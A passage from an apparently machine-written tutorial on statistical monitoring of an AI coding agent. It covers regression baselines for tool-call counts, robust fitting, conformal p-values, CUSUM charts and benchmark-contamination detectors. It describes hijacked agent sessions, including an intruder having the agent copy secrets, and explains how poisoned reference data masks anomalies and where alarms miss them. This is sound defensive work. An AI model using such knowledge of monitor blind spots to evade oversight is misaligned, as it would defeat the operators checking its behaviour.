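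Repeated sessions from one user are not independent. If the 200 sessions came from 20 users with ten sessions each, and differences between users made up 30% of the residual variance, the average residual would be as uncertain as one from 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54 independent sessions. About one user in 30 would average at least 5 calls above the line over the long run, even though nothing was wrong. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that this kind of extra variance can lead to many misleading signals. The operator can fit a separate intercept for each frequent user. For calibration, holding back all of a user's sessions is safer, because otherwise the same users' habits appear in both sets and the baseline looks more accurate than it will be for new users.

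When the residuals look acceptable, the operator records the coefficients and the residual standard deviation. The operator also records the dates, the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and logging code, and which sessions were removed and why. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a rise in the residuals coincided with a change in the agent.

### Anomalies inside the reference data

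Staff who check 200 sessions may miss some anomalies. Those anomalies then help to define normal operation, and they can hide themselves.

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If somebody records the fourth as 63.1, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, well below a typical cutoff of 2.5. This is called masking. If we instead use the median and a measure of spread based on the median distance from it, the wrong value is 1,277.5 times that spread above the median. A distorted fit can also make good points look like outliers, which is called swamping.

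The same thing can happen to a fitted line. Suppose somebody had hijacked ten of the coding agent's 200 reference sessions, adding 20 calls to each, and the checkers had missed it. The table compares clean reference data with two versions of this mistake. In one, the ten sessions have ordinary task sizes, and in the other, they all name eight files. The last two columns show how many new sessions with 20 extra calls the alarm would detect, with the threshold still at three residual standard deviations.

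| Reference data | Fitted line | Residual SD | Alarm threshold | Detection, 3 files | Detection, 8 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 + 4x | 5.0 | 15.0 | 84% | 84% |
| Ten hijacked, ordinary sizes | 7 + 4x | 6.6 | 19.9 | 43% | 43% |
| Ten hijacked, all with 8 files | 2.4 + 5.4x | 6.1 | 18.3 | 58% | 11% |

If the ten hijacked sessions have ordinary task sizes, they raise the line by only one call, and most of the damage comes from the inflated spread. If all ten name eight files, they tilt the line towards themselves. It then predicts 46 calls for an eight-file task instead of 38, so a new session like the hijacked ones lies only 12 calls above it on average.

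This is hard to detect from leverage. A single eight-file session among the 200 would have a leverage of 0.058, but each of the ten has only 0.039 because the other nine increase the spread of x. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) describes the same problem, in which points with small individual leverages together form a high-leverage group.

Hubert and colleagues report that Philips measured nine characteristics of 677 metal parts for television sets from a new production line. Distances from the ordinary mean, scaled by the ordinary variances and correlations, showed only a few isolated outliers. After the analysts estimated the centre and spread from the most tightly grouped subset of the data, parts from about number 491 to 565 were clearly abnormal, and the measurements also changed markedly after the first 100 parts. Philips engineers investigated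 and interpreted both findings.

### Robust fitting

Robust regression is meant to recover the line the operator would have fitted without the outliers. In ordinary least squares, a session's pull on the line is proportional to its residual. Peter Huber's method caps that pull once the residual passes a chosen cutoff, often 1.345 standard deviations, so a session 40 calls above the line pulls no harder than one 7 calls above it.

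In the example with ordinary task sizes, Huber's method would leave the line about 0.4 calls too high instead of 1. *Fast Approximate L∞ Minimization* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2013) points out that the method does much less against bad leverage points, because it limits the effect of an unusual y but not of an unusual x. If the ten hijacked sessions all named eight files, the line at eight files would still be about 5 calls too high, compared with 8 for least squares.

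Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, ignores the worst-fitting points. The operator picks a number h, such as 150 of the 200 sessions, and the method looks for the line with the smallest sum of the h smallest squared residuals. In practice, software fits lines to many small random samples. For each line, it keeps the 150 closest sessions, refits, and repeats until the set stops changing. It then returns the line with the smallest sum.

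The breakdown value of a method is the smallest share of bad data that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. For least squares it is practically zero, since a single bad session can do this. For least trimmed squares it is about (n − h)/n, which is 25% here, and it can reach about 50% if h is near half the data. Hubert and colleagues usually set h at 75% of the data in a closely related method, and they cite an estimate that it is quite common for 10% of the data to be outliers.

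Ignoring 50 sessions makes the line less precise when most of them are good. A common compromise is to use the trimmed fit only to identify outliers, then run ordinary least squares on everything else. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) warns that this can flag too many points, so the final line may not describe the relationship the analyst wanted. It recommends removing at least the bad leverage points, which distort the fit most.

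### When removing an outlier is unjustified

A large residual alone justifies reading the session's log but not deleting the session. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise removing unusual values that have an assignable cause, and warn that removing valid data biases the estimates.

Suppose all 200 sessions are normal and the operator deletes every one more than two standard deviations from the line. This removes about nine sessions and lowers the residual standard deviation from 5 calls to 4.4. An alarm set at three standard deviations then triggers at 13.2 calls above the line instead of 15, and the false-alarm rate triples from about one in 740 to one in 240.

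A cutoff also has to allow for the number of sessions, because a larger sample contains more extreme values by chance. Chauvenet's criterion, from 1863, rejects a point if the expected number of points at least that extreme in the whole sample is less than one half. For 200 sessions, this means a cutoff of about 3.02 standard deviations, or 15.1 calls. The operator would still have a 39% chance of rejecting at least one session from perfectly normal data. Maples, Reichart and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Chauvenet Outlier Rejection*, add that outliers distort the mean and standard deviation the criterion relies on. Their version starts with robust measures such as the median and moves to more precise ones as it removes outliers.

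No cutoff perfectly separates normal sessions from hijacked ones. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) notes that the residuals of good and outlying points can overlap even if the analyst knows the true coefficients. If hijacking adds 20 calls, a cutoff 10 calls above the fitted value flags 2.3% of normal sessions and misses 2.3% of hijacked ones.

Some outliers are correct observations from a population the operator forgot to include. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the temperature and brightness of 47 stars. Most follow a rising line, but four giant stars are cool and very bright, and they tilt the least-squares line so far that it slopes downwards. A robust line follows the majority, so the giants stand out as outliers even though their measurements are correct.

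The ten eight-file sessions are ambiguous in the same way. They might be hijacked, or legitimate tasks of that size might take 58 calls because the relationship curves upwards. The residuals are identical in both cases, so a trimmed fit would discard the sessions either way. If the logs show legitimate work, the operator should keep the sessions and fit a curve.

### ConStat and contaminated benchmarks

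To detect benchmark contamination, which inflates a model's scores, *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) fits a relationship that predicts a model's score on a benchmark from its score on a similar reference benchmark. The reference may be a set of reworded questions, new questions of the same type, or a different test of the same skill.

They took 20 models from reputable developers, plus a hypothetical one that guesses at random, and ranked the scores on each benchmark separately. They then paired scores of equal rank and fitted a smooth curve through the pairs. In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, and the curve predicts 37% on the original benchmark. The model scores 72% there, so the residual is 35 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain a residual, they repeated the calculation many times on random resamples of both the models and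 the questions.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, 46 on the original wording and 15 on rephrased versions. With reworded questions as the reference, ConStat detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. With new questions, it detected 98% of all 61. The best competing method reached 85% and 70% respectively, although its thresholds had been tuned on questions known to be clean. Estimated and true inflation agreed closely (r² = 0.94). Because all 61 models were contaminated, these results don't provide a false-alarm rate.

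The reference models might be contaminated too, so Dekoninck and colleagues tested each one against the others. They found four cases where a model scored 3 to 8 points higher on a benchmark than on new questions of the same type. They dropped Mistral-7b-v0.1, which accounted for two of the cases, but kept two Llama models that were probably contaminated, to avoid more false alarms. A contaminated reference model raises the expected score, so the test misses more contamination but wrongly flags fewer clean models. The test can then measure contamination only relative to the reference set.

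A large residual can also have an innocent cause. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, another mathematics test. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires an immediate choice between options. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this explains the gap, because Phi-2's training concentrated on reasoning.

### DualEval's clean and contaminated baselines

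ConStat gives one residual for a model's whole score on a benchmark, whereas *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates one for every answer. *DualEval* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions in coding, mathematics and other specialist subjects. Half the questions in each subject had answers that could be marked right or wrong. The rest were open-ended prompts from LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and a model trained on human preferences scored the responses to these prompts.

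The baseline comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, which is how steeply success rises with ability. The expected probability of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The fit chooses all these numbers together, from the right and wrong answers and from comparisons between the scores of open-ended responses. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standardized residual is

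(y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

with a tiny constant added under the root to avoid dividing by zero. One coding question that none of the 18 models solved has b = 1.57 and a = 4.4. A model of average ability, which is zero on this scale, has a p of about 0.001, so a right answer from it would have a residual of about 32. A right answer on an easy question with p = 0.9 has a residual of only 0.33. The method therefore can't reveal that a model memorised a question it would probably have solved anyway.

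For an open-ended response, the residual is the average gap between how strongly the scores favour it over other models' responses and how strongly the fit predicts they will. The average excludes comparisons that are close to a tie or in which both responses are poor.

Li and colleagues then contaminated the data on purpose. For right-or-wrong questions, they multiplied the model's overall accuracy by the question's overall accuracy and changed some of the wrong answers with the lowest products to right. For open-ended questions, they raised the scores of some responses in the lowest-scoring 30% by two standard deviations each. They used contamination rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, with five random selections at each rate.

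The study compared two detectors that use the same residuals but different baselines. One fits the baseline on the original data and applies it to the contaminated data, while the other fits it on the contaminated data. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision as the detection rate goes from 0 to 100%.

| Detector | Altered answers | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
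| Fitted on clean data | Right or wrong | above 0.995 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Fitted on clean data | Open-ended | 0.93–0.98 | 0.28–0.83 |
| Fitted on contaminated data | Both kinds | above chance, but lower | above chance, but lower |

The second detector is weaker because the false successes affect the fit. Each one raises the model's estimated ability and lowers the question's estimated difficulty, so the success looks less surprising. Li and colleagues recommend that benchmark operators keep a clean snapshot of the data and the fit, and check new submissions against it.

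The comparison supports that advice, but the near-perfect AUROC probably overstates what an operator would achieve. The selection rule favours questions that no model solved, where a false success produces an enormous residual. The clean baseline was also fitted to the original wrong answers to the questions that Li and colleagues altered, whereas an operator has no earlier answers to fit for a newly submitted model. Including those answers matters more here than it would for a straight line, because the fit estimates two numbers for each question from only 18 models.

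In the unaltered data, the examples Li and colleagues give have much smaller residuals, from 3.6 to 5.4. GPT-4.1, which ranked 16th of the 18 models in mathematics, correctly completed a number sequence when its chance of success under the baseline was 4%, for a residual of 4.8. The sequence may have been in its training data, or the model may have guessed. The question had four options, so a blind guess would succeed 25% of the time, but the fitted curve falls towards zero for weak models. If the baseline probability were 25%, the residual would be 1.7. Li and colleagues name guessing as a possible explanation and call these cases candidates, not verified contamination.

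## Setting the alarm threshold for a single output

The coding agent's alarm at 15 calls flags one normal session in 741 if the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of exactly 5. An operator can't be certain of either condition. To set a threshold, the operator has to turn residuals into scores with a known false-alarm rate, then decide how many false alarms to accept for each anomaly caught.

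### Studentized residuals

The simplest score is the residual divided by s, the residual standard deviation, which gives 20/5 = 4 for session A. A studentized residual instead divides the residual by the standard error for that particular session. For a new session, this is the standard error of prediction given earlier, which grows as the task's size gets further from the average. For a session in the reference data, it is s × √(1 − leverage), because a session with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself and shrinks its own residual. Analysts often recalculate s without the session being scored, so that an extreme value can't inflate the s used to judge it.

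Session A has a studentized residual of 3.99 and session B has one of 1.57. If the errors are normally distributed, the studentized residual of a new ordinary session follows a t distribution with n − 2 = 198 degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. To flag one ordinary session in 741, the threshold therefore has to be 3.04 instead of 3. That threshold is 15.2 calls above the fitted line for a three-file task and 16.5 for a 12-file task, so a flat limit of 15 calls is a good approximation for most sessions.

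This score assumes that the line has the right form and that the residuals are independent, normal and equally spread at every task size. Normality matters a lot because the threshold lies in the tail, where 200 sessions provide almost no data. If the residuals instead followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 5, the alarm at 15 calls would flag one ordinary session in 171. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) warns that averaging or transforming skewed data often helps less than analysts expect, because control limits are so far out in the tails.

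### Limits set from estimated parameters

Even if the residuals are normal, the operator only has estimates of the line and the spread. Statisticians have studied this problem for control charts with limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. If the parameters are known, the run length of such a chart, which is the number of observations until a false alarm, has a mean and a standard deviation of 370.

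Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated what happens when the baseline's parameters aren't known. He drew reference observations from a normal distribution, estimated the limits, and then drew new observations until one fell outside. With 200 reference observations, the mean run length was 459 and the standard deviation 680. A few extremely long runs made the mean longer than it would be with known parameters, but there were also more very short runs, so the longer mean isn't an improvement. He advised using at least 300 observations, although it took about 2,000 for the charts to behave essentially as if the parameters were known.

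These figures are averages over many users, each with a different reference sample, but an operator has only one sample. In 2015, Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that no realistic sample size can make a user confident that the chart's average run length is close to the intended one. For example, if many operators each fitted a line to 200 of the coding agent's sessions and set the alarm at three of their own residual standard deviations, about two-thirds of them would have a false-alarm rate between one in 430 and one in 1,300 for tasks of average size. The rest would fall outside that range.

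Does and colleagues recommend widening the limits until the chart meets its target with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the coding agent, this raises the alarm threshold from 15 calls to about 16.1. The operator can then be 90% confident that the false-alarm rate for average tasks is no higher than one in 741, but the detection rate for anomalies that add 20 calls falls from 84% to 78%.

Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, considers this approach too conservative and hard to explain to users. He sets limits by the chance of a false alarm within a planned period, averaged over possible reference samples. For example, if the coding agent's parameters were known exactly, its alarm would have a 25% chance of going off falsely within 213 sessions. Knoth also shows why the average run length is a poor target, citing charts adjusted to the same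 average run length. The chart built on 10 reference samples detected a 20% rise in the standard deviation after 13.1 samples, while the one with known parameters took 22.6. The chart with less data was faster because the adjustment had tightened its limits, which also made early false alarms much more likely.

### Mahalanobis distance

An operator who measures several quantities can combine them in one score. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far an observation lies from the mean, allowing for the spread of each quantity and the correlations between them. If z is the list of measurements, μ their means and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances, then

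D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For the coding agent's number of files x and number of calls y, this works out as

D² = ((x − 3) / 1.5)² + (residual / 5)²

The distance therefore reflects both an unusual task size and an unusual number of calls for that size. If both quantities are normally distributed, D² for a normal session exceeds c with probability e^(−c/2), so an alarm threshold of 13.2 flags one in 741 normal sessions.

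| Session | Files named | Tool calls | Residual | D² | Alarm at 13.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 38 | +20 | 16.0 | alarm |
| B | 7 | 42 | +8 | 9.7 | no alarm |
| Intruder's task | 12 | 54 | 0 | 36.0 | alarm |

The distance catches the intruder who had the agent copy secrets from 12 files, whom the residual missed. But for hijacked sessions that add 20 calls to tasks of ordinary size, the detection rate falls from 84% to 69% at the same false-alarm rate, because part of the score now measures variation in task size. A legitimate nine-file task that takes exactly the predicted 42 calls also sets off the alarm. The distance is the better score if an unusual task is itself worth investigating, and the residual is better if users may bring tasks of any size.

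If k quantities are jointly Gaussian and the operator knows their means and covariances, D² for normal sessions follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Twenty quantities have 210 variances and covariances, which 200 sessions are too few to estimate well. The control-chart version, Hotelling's T², also assumes that successive observations are independent. Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, say that quantities are rarely jointly Gaussian in practice. They fit a distribution to each quantity separately and link them with a copula, a function that describes how the quantities depend on each other. Their chart raises an alarm when the estimated joint density of an observation is too low. It can therefore flag an observation that is within the limits for every quantity, and accept one that is outside a limit but fits the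 usual relationship.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value replaces the assumed distribution with a ranking of the new session's score among the scores of the calibration data, the trusted sessions held back from the fit. As Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it, the p-value of a new session is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

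where n is the number of calibration scores. The score can be any number that rises with suspicion, including a studentized residual or a Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose the operator checks another 200 sessions for calibration. About 11 of them should have residuals of at least 8 calls, so session B has a p-value of around 12/201, or 6%. The largest residual among the 200 would usually be about 14 calls. Session A's residual would probably exceed all of them, giving it a p-value of 1/201, or 0.5%, the same as a session 200 calls above the line.

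The calculation relies on exchangeability, which means the calibration sessions and a new normal session could swap places without changing their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. It comes first with probability 1/201 and in the top two with probability 2/201, so an alarm at p ≤ α has a false-alarm probability of at most α, whatever the distribution of scores. Adding 1 to the count includes the new session in its own ranking, which makes the guarantee exact. It also prevents a finite sample from giving a p-value of zero, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) points out.

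The guarantee holds even if the fitted line is bad, though a bad line detects fewer anomalies because normal residuals are larger. But exchangeability fails if the operator uses the calibration sessions to fit the line, if successive sessions influence each other, or if the agent changes after calibration. The physics paper suggests checking for problems by calculating p-values for fresh data known to be normal. These should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if 25% of new trusted sessions have a p-value below 0.1, something is wrong.

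False-alarm rates can also differ between groups even when the overall guarantee holds. If large tasks have more scatter, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate overall may flag 5% of large tasks and almost no small ones. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) deals with this in a particle detector by ranking each shower of particles only against calibration photons in the same energy range. If the ranges and the score are fixed in advance, the guarantee holds within each range. But splitting the data leaves less calibration data in each group. If the operator splits 200 coding sessions into four equal groups by task size, the smallest possible p-value in each group is 1/51, or about 2%.

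### What a finite calibration set can support

With 200 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so an alarm with a threshold below about 0.5% can never go off. A target false-alarm rate of one in 741 requires at least 740 calibration scores.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the false-alarm rate for one particular set. If the scores are independent and continuous, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. A 1% threshold with 200 scores gives Beta(2, 199), which has a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The operator then has about a 9% chance of a rate above 2% and a similar chance of one below 0.25%. The standard deviation falls to 0.3 points with 1,000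 scores and 0.1 with 10,000.

A lower target false-alarm rate requires far more data. With 740 calibration scores and a target of one in 741, the threshold is the largest score, and the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is as large as its mean. The rate has a 5% chance of being more than three times the target. The operator would need about 74,000 trusted sessions to bring the standard deviation down to a tenth of the mean.

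Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they hold for one fixed calibration set at every threshold at once. One version, at 90% confidence, raises the smallest p-value from 200 scores to 2.3%, so an alarm set at 1% could never go off. An operator who fixes one threshold in advance can do better by flagging only sessions whose scores exceed every calibration score. With this rule, the operator needs 230 calibration scores to be 90% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, and about 1,700 to be equally confident that it is at most one in 741.

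The normal model gave the same confidence for one in 741 with 200 sessions and an alarm at 16.1 calls. The other 1,500 sessions are needed to avoid assuming anything about the tail. When reference data are plentiful, Does and colleagues recommend methods that assume no distribution, and otherwise they recommend assuming one. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe ways to get more from a small sample, such as fitting the detector several times and scoring each observation with a version fitted without it. These methods allow smaller p-values but don't keep the exact guarantee.

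### Testing thousands of sessions

At one false alarm per 741 normal sessions, 10,000 normal sessions will produce about 13 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of having any false alarm by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5% over 10,000 sessions, a session should raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. Under the normal model, this puts the threshold at 22.1 calls, which detects only 34% of anomalies that add 20 calls. Conformal p-values that small would require at least 199,999 calibration scores.

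The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged sessions that are normal, counted as zero if the detector flags nothing. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as the share of investigation effort that is wasted. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it in a batch of m sessions as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most (k/m) × α.
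3. Flag the k sessions with the smallest p-values.

The threshold becomes more lenient when a batch contains many small p-values, because more of them are then likely to come from real anomalies. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 sessions are anomalies that add 20 calls on average, and α is 10%. Under the normal model, the procedure would typically put the threshold near 19 calls and catch between five and six of the anomalies on average, with less than one false alarm.

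Bonferroni fits cases where a single false alarm does serious harm, such as when an alarm automatically suspends a user's account. False-discovery-rate control fits a batch of alerts sent to reviewers who can tolerate some false ones, but it can't flag anything until the whole batch is in. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for sessions arriving one at a time are more conservative because they can't use later p-values.

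All conformal p-values from one calibration set depend on the same scores, so an unlucky set distorts them all. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomaly, is not valid under this dependence. With three times as many test points as calibration points, its nominal 5% test gave a false alarm 20.5% of the time in large samples.

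The size of the calibration set matters here too. With only 200 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 1/201. In a batch of 10,000 sessions, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would therefore flag either no sessions or at least 498.

The operator can also run many tests on a single session. With 20 residuals per session, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 20, which is stricter than necessary when the residuals are correlated. The calorimeter paper instead takes the largest score across all regions of a shower before calculating the p-value. The operator could likewise rank a session's largest standardized residual against the largest from each calibration session, which accounts for the number of tests and their correlations.

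### From false-alarm rate to precision

A p-value of 0.5% doesn't mean that a session has a 0.5% chance of being normal. That chance also depends on prevalence, the share of all sessions that are anomalies. If N sessions have prevalence π, the alarm flags N × π × (detection rate) anomalies and N × (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate) normal sessions. Precision is the first number divided by the total, and N cancels:

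precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 coding sessions are anomalies that average 20 extra calls, with the usual standard deviation of 5. The alarm at 15 extra calls detects 84.1% of the anomalies, or 8.4. It also flags 0.135% of the 9,990 normal sessions, or 13.5. Precision is 8.4 / (8.4 + 13.5) = 38%, so 62% of the alarms are false even though only one normal session in 741 triggers an alarm.

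The same alarm would have a precision of 86% if 100 of the 10,000 sessions were anomalies, and 6% if only one were. Precision also depends on the size of the anomalies. If the original ten added only 10 calls each, the alarm would catch 1.6 of them on average, and precision would drop to about 11%. A distribution shift that makes normal sessions set off the alarm more often lowers precision further.

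### Review capacity and the cost of a miss

The table compares the consequences of different thresholds for the same 10,000 sessions and 10 anomalies. The last two columns add the work of reading every flagged log to the harm from missed anomalies, with both measured in log reviews. Each column assumes a different amount of harm per miss.

| Alarm threshold (calls) | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision | Total cost, miss = 20 reviews | Total cost, miss = 100 reviews |
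|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 227 | 4% | 242 | 260 |
| 12.5 | 9.3 | 62 | 13% | 85 | 138 |
| 15 | 8.4 | 13.5 | 38% | 54 | 181 |
| 17.5 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 75% | 71 | 318 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 94% | 105 | 505 |

If staff can read 22 logs for every 10,000 sessions, they can review every session flagged at a threshold of 15 calls. If they can read only nine, the threshold has to rise to about 17.5, and the alarm misses roughly three of the ten anomalies. Lowering the threshold from 15 to 12.5 means reading about 50 more logs to catch 0.9 more anomalies, which is worthwhile if missing an anomaly is worse than having to read about 54 more logs.

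The same reasoning gives the best threshold directly. A log is worth reading if the probability that it contains an anomaly, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the cost of a review. In this example, dividing the normal curve centred on 20 by the one centred on zero and multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives

odds of an anomaly at residual r = e^(0.8r − 8) / 999

An output with exactly 15 calls has about a 5% probability of being anomalous. The average for all alarms is much higher, at 38%, because most anomalies have more than 15 calls. The threshold of 15 is therefore right if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a review. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best threshold is 12.9 calls, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, 10 calls.

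At 10 calls, though, 96% of the alarms are false, and the calculation assumes that reviewers read every log with equal care. According to Does and colleagues, too many false alarms can lead people to ignore a monitoring system altogether. If that happened, the lower threshold would catch fewer anomalies than the table shows.

The operator also has to estimate the prevalence, the size of the anomalies and the cost of a miss, usually from very few confirmed cases. Published evidence offers limited help. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) found that studies of how uncertainty affects monitoring were mostly based on models, with less evidence from real use where a statistical result has to support a decision about costs. The operator can look for misses by reviewing a small random sample of sessions that did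 not set off the alarm, but at a prevalence of one in 1,000, a sample of 200 would probably contain none.

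## Detecting sustained change in a stream of outputs

Suppose a model update adds 5 calls, or one residual standard deviation, to every session of the invented coding agent. The alarm goes off when a session runs 15 calls above the baseline, so ordinary scatter now has to supply only 10 of them. This happens in about one session in 44, compared with one in 741 before the update. The operator would wait 44 sessions on average for the first alarm, and might then dismiss it as one odd session.

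The alarm is slow to detect a sustained change because it evaluates each session separately. Three consecutive sessions that are 6, 4 and 9 calls above the baseline would not trigger it, although together they suggest a change.

### CUSUM and moving-average charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one session to the next. Let z be the residual divided by its standard deviation of 5 calls. The chart starts at S = 0, and after each session the operator calculates

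S = max(0, S + z − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes S drift downwards in normal operation, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up credit against a later change. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, eight sessions after the update might look like this:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
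| Residual (calls) | +7 | +2 | +9 | −1 | +6 | +12 | +3 | +8 |
| z | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the eighth session, although no residual came near 15 calls. The last time S was zero gives a rough date for the change, which the operator can compare with the record of updates.

The best k is half the shift, δ, that the operator wants to detect. If the residuals are normal, the log-likelihood ratio of z after the shift versus before it is δ(z − δ/2), so a chart with k = δ/2 adds up the evidence for that shift. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a chart with this k detects a shift of δ sooner than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms. A shift of one standard deviation gives k = 0.5, the usual default.

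The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is an average in which old sessions gradually lose weight:

E = λz + (1 − λ)E

With λ = 0.1, the latest session has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. In normal operation, the standard deviation of E is √(λ/(2 − λ)) = 0.23 times that of a single session, or about 1.1 calls. After the update, the expected value of E is 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) calls after n sessions, so it passes a limit of 3.2 calls after about ten. With that limit, the chart detects the change roughly as fast as the CUSUM, and false alarms are about as rare. E also shows how far the agent currently is from the baseline. With λ = 1, the chart is the same as the single-session alarm.

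### Average run length

The average run length is the mean number of observations until a chart raises an alarm. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the average should be high. After a change, the average is the mean delay in detecting it and should be low.

The last column below lists the average run lengths that the software company SAS publishes for one-sided CUSUM charts. The values in the single-session alarm column follow from the normal distribution.

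| Extra calls per session | In standard deviations | Alarm at 15 calls | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 741 | 931 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 336 | 142 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 161 | 38 |
| 5 | 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The statistics package JMP includes a similar comparison, which gives 43.96 and 10.4 for a shift of one standard deviation. With no shift, its figures are only 370 and 465, because its charts also detect downward shifts.

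The CUSUM detects the model update about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. It is slower to detect very large shifts, and on its own it would usually miss session A, whose 20 extra calls add only 3.5 to S. An operator who runs both alarms will catch both kinds of change, but will get a false alarm about every 400 sessions.

Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only slightly. In SAS's table, as h increases from 4 to 5 to 6, the average time between false alarms rises from 335 to 931 to 2,553 sessions. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises only from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4 sessions.

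The time to a false alarm varies widely around these averages. Even when the average is 931 sessions, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100. The table's figures also hold only if the operator knows the line exactly. With 200 reference sessions, the height of the coding agent's line has a standard error of 0.35 calls. An error of that size is negligible for one session, but the CUSUM adds it at every session. A line 0.35 calls too low would cut the average time between false alarms to about 530 sessions, and one 0.35 calls too high would raise it to about 1,700.

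### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal test martingales don't need a known line, a known spread or normal residuals. The operator ranks each new session's residual among the residuals from all sessions so far, including the new one, and breaks ties at random. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) explains that the resulting p-values are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1 if the sessions are exchangeable.

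An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against that even distribution. One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p after each session. A large residual with a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a small one with a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the capital is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value. *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes the skill in choosing a bet as making the capital grow quickly when exchangeability fails, since a fair bet has no average gain when exchangeability holds.

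The gambler can still get lucky in a fair game, but Ville's inequality (1939) limits the probability of this. If the gambler's capital starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

After the model update, large residuals become common and p-values cluster near zero. If the gambler starts at the update and has a long record to rank against, the 1.5 − p bet typically grows by about 23% per session and reaches 100 after about 22 sessions. That is about twice as long as the CUSUM takes, but the operator gets a much stricter guarantee without assuming a distribution.

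The delay depends heavily on when the change happens. The bet is fair on average, but only because rare lucky gamblers win enough to offset the typical gambler's loss of about 4% of capital per normal session. After 200 normal sessions, the typical capital is about 0.0001. The gambler then has to win back what was lost, so the alarm would come about 65 sessions after the change. The changed sessions also join the record and gradually come to look normal, which slows the capital's growth further.

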